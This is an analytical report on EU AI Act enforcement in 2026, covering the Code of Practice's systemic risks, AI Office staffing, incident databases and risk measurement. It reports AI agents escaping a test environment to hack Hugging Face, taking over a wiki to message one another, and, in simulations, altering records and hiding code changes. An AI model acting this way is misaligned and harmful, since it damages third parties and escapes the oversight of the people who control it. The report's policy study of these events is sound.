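The dispute soon reached Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology policy. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of organisations told her they were concerned about the "downgrading" of measures on fundamental rights and sexual abuse imagery to voluntary ones.

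Eight politicians who had negotiated the Act also wrote to Virkkunen. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the work on it in the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the national governments during Spain's presidency. They argued that the drafters had confused how a model is classified with which risks its developer must assess. In their view, capabilities help determine whether a model belongs in the upper level, but the developer of any model in that level must assess all the systemic risks it poses, including those to fundamental rights and democracy. They wrote that they had never intended to make those assessments voluntary, and they asked Virkkunen to reject any Code that did not protect these principles.

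The negotiators' account is good evidence of what they meant, but the definition they agreed on mentions both fundamental rights and risks "specific to" high-impact capabilities, so each side can cite part of the text. The negotiators also overstated the change when they called these assessments entirely voluntary, because a company had to assess any risk it foresaw that was specific to its model's capabilities. But their worry was justified in practice, because each company would decide for itself whether a risk met that test.

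### The final text

The compulsory list did not grow again. In July 2025 Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, gave four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** risks from enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to develop or use such weapons, or by making the weapons much more harmful.
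- **Loss of control:** the risk that people can no longer count on being able to steer a model, change it or switch it off. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and models that improve AI by themselves.
- **Cyber offence:** risks from enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** risks from enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised messages.

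The compulsory list now barely mentions discrimination outside the entry on manipulation, which refers to the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics, such as race or sex.

Every company that signs must assess these four risks. It must also look for others, and the final text is stricter about this than the third draft was. The company first lists risks that its model could pose and that could be systemic. It starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples that the company must draw on, including non-discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

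When compiling the list, the company must consider what it knows about serious incidents and near misses, along with relevant information from the AI Office and the Scientific Panel. The company can therefore add a risk because of observed harms, and officials can point out one it has overlooked.

The company then analyses each candidate risk and decides whether it is systemic. The essential characteristics come from the Act's definition, including the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Speed, irreversibility and a few similar features are only "contributing characteristics" under the Code.

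So the developer behind the hiring software must at least consider discrimination. It could then decide that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because weaker models discriminate too, and not assess it further. It would have to describe this process to the AI Office, which could disagree. The critics of the third draft wanted the assessment to be automatic, but they got only a duty to consider these risks and explain the result.

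The drafters also kept a precautionary principle, which helps explain why they did not wait for more evidence. Signatories recognise that precaution is important, particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, and agree to extrapolate from trends in research and adoption when identifying risks. This allows companies to act on forecasts, although Hugging Face and CDT Europe had asked for priorities based on existing evidence.

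### What a place on the list brings

Once a company has identified a risk as systemic, it must write scenarios of how the harm could occur, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and monitor the model after release. It may go ahead with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards.

For the four specified risks, the company must define its own levels of danger, called risk tiers, which are separate from the Act's legal tiers. They must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For biological weapons, a company might set a tier at which the model gives a novice substantial help with making a pathogen, and describe the safeguards it would then need. For any other systemic risk, the company can use different criteria if tiers are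 unsuitable.

Independent evaluators must also test the model for each systemic risk, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests, so each additional risk could take weeks of scarce expert time. While the third draft was under discussion, CDT noted that outside assessors only had to examine the risks the company had selected and did not have to look for omissions. Samwald and colleagues likewise tied the final requirement to the systemic risks a company identifies.

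The company puts the results in a Model Report, which it normally gives to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the company must justify why the risks are acceptable, describe its safeguards and provide all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. It generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

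These reports are likely to influence which cases officials take up. Suppose one company fails to test its model for help with biological weapons, and another considers discrimination but decides it isn't systemic. Officials can spot the first failure by reading the report, since the test is compulsory and its results are missing. To challenge the second company, they would have to show its judgement was wrong, probably with evidence they had gathered themselves. An office with few technical staff will find the first case much easier, even if the second model is harming more people.

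Incident reports partly offset this advantage because they are not limited to the four risks. If a model's involvement led to a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, a company that has signed must report it within 15 days of learning of that involvement. The deadlines for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure are shorter and match those for high-risk systems, and companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But a developer can only report incidents it knows about, and people rejected by hiring software may not know whether a model was involved or which one it was.

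When the Code came out, the experts who wrote this chapter suggested that the Commission narrow its focus further. Their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, proposed enforcement priorities stating that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had written the chapter on the assumption that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and they feared that the compute threshold would soon capture hundreds of models. Such priorities would help the AI Office concentrate on the most advanced models, but they would also make it harder to use these duties against discrimination.

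The European Commission described these risks more broadly when its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Its public notice listed threats to fundamental rights, alongside the four specified risks, as an example of what developers must address. The notice did not change the Code, so developers that have signed it can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of their model. However, the notice gives those that do so reason to expect questions from the AI Office.

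## How many enforcers are there, and what have they worked on?

At the end of July 2026, days before it gained its enforcement powers over models, the EU's AI Office had 145 staff in six teams. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that 34 of them worked in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. These two teams are the most likely to handle enforcement, so roughly half the office could work on cases.

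Other counts from that summer differ slightly. In June Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 were in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. On 28 July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that wields the new powers had 36 people. Departures or different ways of counting could explain these small gaps.

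Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, so she may have been counting just one of the two teams. She wanted the office to concentrate those staff on the few companies that develop the most capable models. She said it could start with cyber risks but should not ignore biological risks or loss of control just because nobody had yet seen a "warning shot".

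The AI Office is also the only supervisor of many chatbots and of AI built into very large platforms, and the published figures do not show how many people work on supervising them. If the office followed Touzet's advice with its current staff, many complaints about these products would have to wait.

### Can the AI Office grow?

The Commission has proposed adding 38 posts to the AI Office, an increase of about a quarter. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026), in the Taiwanese outlet ShotNews, describes the expansion as if it had already happened, but Soares reported that the posts still depended on the EU budget for 2027.

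Even if all the recruits joined the two enforcement teams, those teams would have only 110 people. The think tank Pour Demain has estimated that supervising models will take 160 people by 2030. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units.

The number of people the office needs depends mostly on how much testing it does itself. Suppose it wanted to repeat the tests for the four compulsory risks in the Code of Practice on one model from each of ten companies. If three people spent 20 working days on each risk for each model, the tests would take 2,400 person-days, or about 11 people for a year. If each company released three models a year, the tests would occupy 33 people, nearly the whole safety team, leaving almost nobody to read reports or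 follow up incidents. The office will therefore probably have to rely on companies' own results for most models and check only a few itself.

The office has grown more slowly than planned. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. The following July it had 145, so it either hired fewer people than intended or lost some staff.

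Transformer reported several obstacles to hiring at the European Commission. Recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000, taxed very lightly, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must also be EU citizens, and the Commission is under pressure to balance nationalities.

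Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Its initial funding was £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. The institute accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, and at least two people had left the AI Office for it that year. The institute had no AI law to enforce, whereas the AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities.

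The office has since filled at least one important vacancy. In autumn 2025 it still lacked a lead scientific adviser, whose job includes evaluating models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it had appointed one by December 2026.

It can also get outside help. *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts to the Scientific Panel. Their fields include capability tests, cyber offence, companies' own cybersecurity and the measurement of compute. The panel may help national authorities too, but its expertise would be less useful to an authority with a case about biased hiring software. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also provides technical help. By 10 September it had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both,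 according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

### Are the national authorities ready?

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name the national authorities that enforce most of the rules on AI systems. Marcelin found that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states. In April, Cullen International (2026) surveyed 19 countries and found that few had designated their authorities. Only Denmark, Finland and Italy had a national AI law, and another nine had proposals.

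The latest count is more encouraging. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), published in September, maps 72 bodies, including 41 market surveillance authorities, across the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It classes only Bulgaria and Iceland as having no defined arrangement, so 26 of the 27 member states have at least a plan for who does what.

The counts of eight and 26 ready countries, made six months apart, are not directly comparable. Marcelin counted entries on an official list, while Cabas Arráiz also searched national laws and government decisions and found bodies that the Commission had not yet listed. Twelve of the 72 entries also lack a primary source, such as a law or decree.

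None of these counts covers money or staff, so they cannot show how many member states have funded their authorities. A telecoms regulator that gets a new mandate but no new staff counts the same as a fully staffed agency. This is a realistic worry because nine of the countries in Cullen International's survey gave enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators, which may know a lot about networks but very little about how software ranks job applicants.

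About two thirds of the countries on Cabas Arráiz's map divide the work among existing regulators, such as those for finance, telecoms and data protection. In these countries, the hiring software and the software that controls a power grid could easily go to different regulators. The government would then have made much of the choice between the two cases when it set each regulator's budget, so no official would have to choose between them.

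### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The AI Office's first major test began before its new powers took effect. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack that an autonomous AI agent had carried out from start to finish. The company had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The German broadcaster DW quoted him as saying that his company had already suspected a leading lab because the agent was so sophisticated.

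During an internal test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, as Bastians and Herbosch (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, but OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. This is one reason lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act applies. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests.

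Bastians and Herbosch write that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office as well as to the public. A Commission official reportedly told journalists on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before their incidents became public. The claim about timing comes from a weaker source, an unattributed repost titled *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

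The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, pointed out that almost everything known about the intrusion came from the company responsible for it. Hugging Face had detected the attack on its own, but only OpenAI could explain why its models could leave the test environment.

Two further incidents showed how little officials might learn if a company stayed silent. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, mostly as messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report but would not say when. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company commented publicly.

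On 11 September other researchers described how OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company had filed no formal report about this incident.

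Euractiv also wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident, which contradicts the Commission's statement of 7 September. The Commission is the better source on what it has received. Both accounts could be partly right if OpenAI reported it only after journalists began asking questions, but nobody has confirmed this.

### What the AI Office has done since August

Rules that entered into force on 10 August set out in detail how the Commission evaluates models and runs cases that could end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover matters such as access to models, the choice of independent experts and a company's right to see the case file.

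Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the first formal requests for information to Monday 24 August. That fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on the Wednesday that the Commission had used its powers for the first time "this week". It also fits Cornelißen's less exact date, the end of August.

The requests about safety and security went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that she wanted to know how companies prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitored models after release. The other requests, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored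 informal enquiries.

Cornelißen reports more than 30 recipients without separating the strands, which could suggest that the office had questioned 30 companies about disasters. In Euractiv's account, that number refers to the copyright strand.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably did not receive a request in August. Virkkunen said that the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, and the Commission had said that it was in contact with both labs. The later numbers are also consistent with this, since 黃 reports that each lab had received two requests in total by 25 November, and other reports place one in autumn and the other in November.

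According to Constantin, formal questions replaced dialogue after both labs voluntarily handed over documents and the AI Office judged them insufficient. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the demands on 9 October. That day the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI that improves itself. Virkkunen told the panel that the security questions included whether models ran in environments they could not escape.

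In a second round of questions in November, the Commission asked about the incidents, the companies' response to them, and reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor, as Uuk noted. Both labs had replied by 24 November. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed this the next day but refused to say how many incidents they had reported.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
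|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers begin |
| 10 August | Procedural rules for evaluations and fines enter into force |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms an incident report about the German wiki |
| 11 September | A spokesperson says the Commission could recall models in extreme cases |
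| 9 October | The Scientific Panel meets about loss of control; news breaks of requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 24 November | The last replies to the second requests arrive |
| 2 December | The bans on AI tools for sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material begin to apply |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations of both labs are in preparation |

Those investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission, however, told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had not found OpenAI or Anthropic in breach or fined either company.

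Officials need facts before they can prove a breach, which helps explain why they have spent four months sending letters even though a spokesperson has mentioned recalls. A formal letter also carries more weight than the conversations before it, because a company can be fined for an incorrect or incomplete answer. Three organisations, including Pour Demain, have urged EU leaders to use every enforcement step up to fines and removal from the market. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they also ask for more capacity to verify what companies report about themselves. That second request is probably more urgent, since OpenAI and Anthropic supplied most of the facts on which the AI Office would base a case.

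### The Grok case

Officials took a different route when Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began producing large numbers of sexualised images of people around the start of 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate did not separate altered photographs of real people from entirely generated images, so it does not show how many people were victims. Even if only a small share of the images showed real people, many thousands could have been affected.

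In January the Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act. Manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material had already appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The AI Act would have been of little use then, because its bans did not yet cover systems that generate such material and the Commission's powers over model providers would not begin for another seven months.

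Legislators then wrote the two new bans, which began to apply about eleven months after the scandal, which is quick for EU legislation. It helped that they could add the bans to the AI Omnibus, which was going to pass anyway, that the victims were easy to identify, and that what had gone wrong was clear without a forecast.

If something similar happened now, the AI Office would supervise Grok under the AI Act, because Grok is built into a very large platform. The office could therefore have to divide staff time between sexual deepfakes and writing to OpenAI about escaped agents. National authorities would handle most of the smaller "nudification" websites.

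No authority appears to have announced a case over any banned practice by early December, although the original bans have applied since February 2025. The closest thing to a public case is a discussion on 18 November at the AI Board, where national governments coordinate their work on the Act. Uuk reports that they shared experiences of market surveillance and prohibited practices, but names no case. An authority may have opened a case without publishing it, and a small case could easily go unnoticed in Brussels because dozens of authorities work in many languages.

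### What pattern does the record show?

Almost all the formal steps that have become public under the AI Act since August concern models, but the AI Office's work on models hasn't been only about catastrophic risks. Its largest batch of requests was about copyright, which concerned things companies had allegedly already done. The number of requests is a poor guide to how staff divided their time, because 30 similar letters take far less effort than one difficult technical case, and a missing summary of training data is much easier to prove than an inadequate safeguard against loss of control.

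The AI Office's public work on catastrophic risk has mostly followed incidents. After models broke into other organisations, two leading labs received formal questions about hacking and loss of control, and experts held a special meeting. Help with biological weapons is on the same compulsory list in the Code of Practice as those two risks, but no public step since August has focused on it. This is the imbalance Touzet warned about. Officials may be examining the risk in private, since companies send their test results to the AI Office confidentially.

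That influence is partly justified. A break-in is good evidence that a company's precautions failed, and officials can ask precise questions about it. They have no comparable event for an engineered pandemic, and waiting for one would defeat the main purpose of supervising models.

### Did postponing the high-risk rules tilt enforcement?

The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring but did not postpone the powers over models. Critics can argue that this tilted enforcement towards model risks, and as a description of the law, that is correct.

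However, the delay has probably had little effect on the record so far. If the rules had applied on 2 August as planned, national authorities would have had four months to open cases. Few of the countries in Cullen International's survey had designated authorities by April, and the technical standards for companies were late. Most of the new authorities would have spent those months hiring staff and writing procedures. The AI Office, by contrast, had been talking to model developers for a year and could send formal questions within three weeks.

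The delay could do more damage from 2027 onwards. A government has less reason to fund its authority now if the authority has another sixteen months before it must enforce the high-risk rules, and an authority without cases gains no experience. Some preparation continues. The AI Office has drafted a template to help certain organisations assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights, and is collecting comments until 15 January 2027. This work concerns the same harms as the postponed rules, though it produces no cases.

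Defenders of the postponement can reply that other laws still cover many of these harms. Grok is their best example, because the Commission could investigate X under the Digital Services Act months before the new bans existed. Anyone looking only at the AI Act would have thought officials were ignoring sexual deepfakes.

The reply is weaker for the hiring software, because its maker usually does not run a platform that the Digital Services Act covers. Discrimination law applies, but enforcement often starts with a complaint, and applicants who do not know that software ranked them are unlikely to complain. The high-risk rules would have required the developer to look for discrimination before selling the product.

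Other laws also cover some of the model risks. Breaking into a company's computers is normally a crime, and Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. But police who investigate a break-in do not supervise how OpenAI tests its next model, so few people would say the AI Office should leave the matter to them. The same reasoning applies to hiring software, because a court can compensate one applicant while the developer keeps selling the software to other employers.

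## How well can observed harms and catastrophic risks be measured?

Observed harms are measured less well, and catastrophic risks rest less on guesswork, than people who want officials to concentrate on observed harms often assume. Nobody knows how many applicants biased hiring software has turned away, and since July 2026 researchers have had real cases of AI models attacking computers outside a test. An authority trying to judge which problem is bigger has poor data on both.

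### How the incident databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, relies on contributors to submit cases, mostly as news articles, and on editors to decide which ones qualify. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, so what those people read has a large effect on the database.

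The OECD's monitor, which the Commission used when it reviewed the high-risk list, is automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident is an event in which AI led to harm, and a hazard is one in which it plausibly could. Another model compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones and merges any that seem to match.

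The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), is also often quoted, but its annual incident count comes from the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD monitor counts incidents much more broadly and recorded 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

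Both series are rising quickly, but they don't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a count can rise because people report more, because more people use AI, or because each use does more harm. Only the last means the technology has become more dangerous.

### One event can produce many records

Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had contributed to self-harm, and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three distinct cases remained, involving four people. The first count was higher partly because the monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. Lawsuits over a death are often filed months afterward, so the same death can enter the monitor several times.

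The live version of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 19,660 entries in early December 2026. Two entries dated 4 December appear to describe the same fall in Bitcoin's price. Another from that day covers the Commission's preparations to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. The software labelled it an incident, although the break-ins involved had happened months earlier. An authority that used these counts to set its priorities could treat news of its own investigations as new evidence of harm.

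Hazard entries are even harder to interpret. Recent ones include a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service about catastrophic AI risks and a warning about human extinction from an investor in Anthropic. Both may be right, but a rise in such entries mainly shows that prominent people are talking about these risks more.

Human editors avoid many of these duplicates, but their choices about what to search for create other patterns. The AI Incident Database added 148 records between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that many concerned Kosovo because he found reports of faked election videos there and then searched the local press for earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

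One record can also cover far more harm than another. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for the same kind of chatbot harm, they found 12 records for 2025, which together covered between about 10,000 and 110,000 instances. Some records described one person's case, but two summarised problems across whole platforms and accounted for most of the instances.

### Many harms produce no record at all

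Before a harm reaches a database, someone has to notice it, recognise that AI was responsible, write it down and tell somebody who will publish it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. Mengesha and colleagues describe these steps as a funnel in which the losses compound. If half of the remaining cases got through each of the six steps, fewer than 2% of the original cases would reach the database.

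The first two steps work poorly for biased hiring software because rejected applicants often don't know that software ranked them, but someone who loses money to a faked celebrity video usually works out what happened.

The records fit this explanation. Of the 148 additions that Atherton describes, 27 concerned scams and impersonation, while only five concerned employment, pricing or profiling. The five include allegations that Eightfold AI secretly scored job applicants for employers and that Meta's AI-assisted layoffs disproportionately selected employees on protected leave. These counts do not measure how common scams are relative to unfair decisions about work and money. The AI Incident Database (2026) said that deepfake scams were prominent in its spring additions because they were prominent in the news.

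Harm that builds up slowly can also go unreported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone would report. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, the databases over-represent large companies from the English-speaking world. A small European firm's hiring software could be quite harmful and never appear in them.

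The serious incident reports that the AI Act requires may not fix this soon. Mengesha and colleagues note that these reports will go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them.

### Audits and rates

Auditors can test an AI system for discrimination before any victims come forward. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington had three language models match more than 500 real CVs to 500 job descriptions across nine occupations. They gave the CVs names that Americans associate with white or Black men and women. Only the names changed, so any consistent difference in the results had to come from them. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests, and names associated with women in only 11%.

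This is much better evidence of discrimination than five records in a database. An authority could run the same kind of test on the hiring software by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in a three-year gap for childcare. But the audit doesn't show how many people missed out on a job. To work that out, the authority would need to know how many employers use the software, how many applicants it ranks, and how often recruiters look past the top of the list. Wilson and Caliskan also tested models rather than finished hiring products, and a developer might have corrected the bias before selling a product built on one of them.

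Regulators can calculate a rate of harm directly when they know both the number of harmful events and the amount of use. The data on driverless cars come closest to this, because American law requires companies to report certain crashes and the industry publishes estimates of the miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues combined the crash reports with the mileage estimates. They also estimated how often American users who raised suicide or self-harm with a chatbot received a response that encouraged it or failed to discourage it.

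| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported driverless-car crashes, US | 537 | 1,021 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| Conversations with a harmful chatbot response, US | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of conversations about self-harm | 60% | 33% |

In both cases the total went up while the rate went down. Someone who looked only at the totals would think the products were getting worse, but the rates alone might hide the increase in the number of people being hurt.

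The crash figures are fairly reliable, although most of the crashes damaged property rather than people and the 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated. The chatbot figures are much less reliable. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's published data about ChatGPT and assumed that other companies' chatbots and users behaved similarly. When they allowed for uncertainty, they found only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen. But even if their estimate of four million conversations were a hundred times too high, the OECD monitor, with three cases left, would still have missed almost all of them. Most of those conversations presumably did not end in injury, so the two figures measure different things, but an authority that wants to prevent deaths needs to know about both.

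### What can a model do in a test?

Officials have no count of engineered pandemics, so they have to assess the risk indirectly. One source of evidence is the capability evaluation, in which testers give a model tasks that resemble steps towards the feared outcome. For biological weapons, they might compare how well the model and trained virologists find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure.

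A good score shows that the model has knowledge an attacker could use, but it gives little evidence of how many people would attempt an attack or whether they could do the physical work. A written test may overstate the danger because it leaves out the hard parts of laboratory work, or understate it because the testers had less time and fewer tools than a determined attacker would have.

Small changes in wording can also alter the results of safety tests. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite research in which leading models switched between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5% to 20% of the time after such changes. A company could therefore pass a safety test with one version of a question and fail it with another.

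A perfect test record does not rule out rare failures. As a statistical rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in a number of independent trials, the true failure rate could plausibly still be as high as three divided by that number. After 1,000 flawless trials the limit is 0.3%, so a model that handled a million similar requests a day could fail 3,000 times a day. Levy and Perl contrast AI with aviation, where critical functions such as flight control must fail no more than once in a billion hours. Engineers would need about three billion trouble-free hours to demonstrate that by testing alone, so they rely heavily on tracing and checking every part of the design, which nobody can yet do for a large language model.

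Levy and Perl propose that authorities set an acceptable failure rate and have each system tested statistically against it. Their method covers a system's own random errors but not deliberate attacks, so it would suit automatic braking much better than a model that someone is trying to misuse.

Companies also make it difficult to compare models. Stanford HAI looked at which test results developers had published for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Nearly all the developers reported standard tests of general ability, but most results were missing for shared tests of safety and responsibility, both on social bias and on knowledge useful for weapons. Developers run their own tests, and the AI Office receives some of the results privately, but outsiders have little basis for comparing models' bias or their usefulness to weapon makers.

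### From a capability to a disaster

To turn a test result into a probability, an analyst needs a model of the chain of events that would lead to the disaster, often called a threat model. For a biological attack, someone must want to cause mass death, obtain useful help from an AI system, make the pathogen, release it, and start an outbreak that health services fail to contain. The analyst estimates the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the estimates.

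Uncertainty grows with each estimate multiplied, and a single figure such as "one in 10,000" can hide it. Suppose each of the five estimates could be three times too high or too low. If all the errors went the same way, the answer would be wrong by a factor of 243. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, but the answer could still easily be twelve times too high or too low.

Assessing catastrophic risk is useful because it shows where more evidence would help. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own harmful actions. The report excluded cases in which people's harmful intentions played a central role, so it barely covers biological attacks by terrorists. It is useful to a regulator because critics can challenge particular steps of the argument. Its obvious weakness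 is that Anthropic was judging its own products.

Simulations can supply evidence for some of the steps. Researchers at Anthropic have placed models in invented workplaces and observed some of them altering records, hiding changes to code and mislabelling transcripts. They describe such cases as "concrete anchor points" for threat models that would otherwise be abstract. Once testers know what the behaviour looks like, they can count how often it occurs in other models. But these counts don't reliably show how often it would occur in real workplaces, because the researchers chose situations likely to bring it out.

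### How much do expert forecasts help?

Another approach is to ask people for the probability directly. The best-known attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Specialists in various risks and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events) spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another.

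The median superforecaster gave a chance of about 2% that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 12%. For human extinction from AI, the figures were roughly 0.4% and 3%. Months of argument did little to bring the groups' estimates closer, which suggests that their disagreement went beyond the facts they could show each other.

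The superforecasters' record comes from questions that resolve within a few years, so it is a weaker reason to trust their forecasts of longer-term risks. Neither group forecast AI progress well. Both gave less than a 10% chance that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July, though the specialists were less wrong. This is a reason to treat the low forecasts of catastrophe with some caution, but someone can badly underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill a tenth of humanity.

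Estimates of catastrophic risk also depend on how the question is worded. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely the same outcome was as a result of people's inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, even though the first question already covered that cause. Many respondents probably didn't have a stable number in mind.

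In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published estimates from 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted certain safeguards. Most of the experts expected no model to match the virologists before 2030, but testers found that one already had.

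None of these percentages is a measurement in the way a crash rate is. But the panel's estimate connects a test that anyone qualified can repeat to a risk and to measures that might reduce it, so a regulator could do more with it than with a single probability of human extinction.

### Deciding before the evidence is complete

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and written by more than 100 experts, describes incomplete evidence on both observed harms and catastrophic risks. According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026), the report says that scams, blackmail, non-consensual sexual images and some cyberattacks are already happening, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. The report also finds limited evidence on how well companies' safeguards work in practice.

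The report calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, people may suffer serious harm. The dilemma applies to the hiring software as well as to catastrophes.

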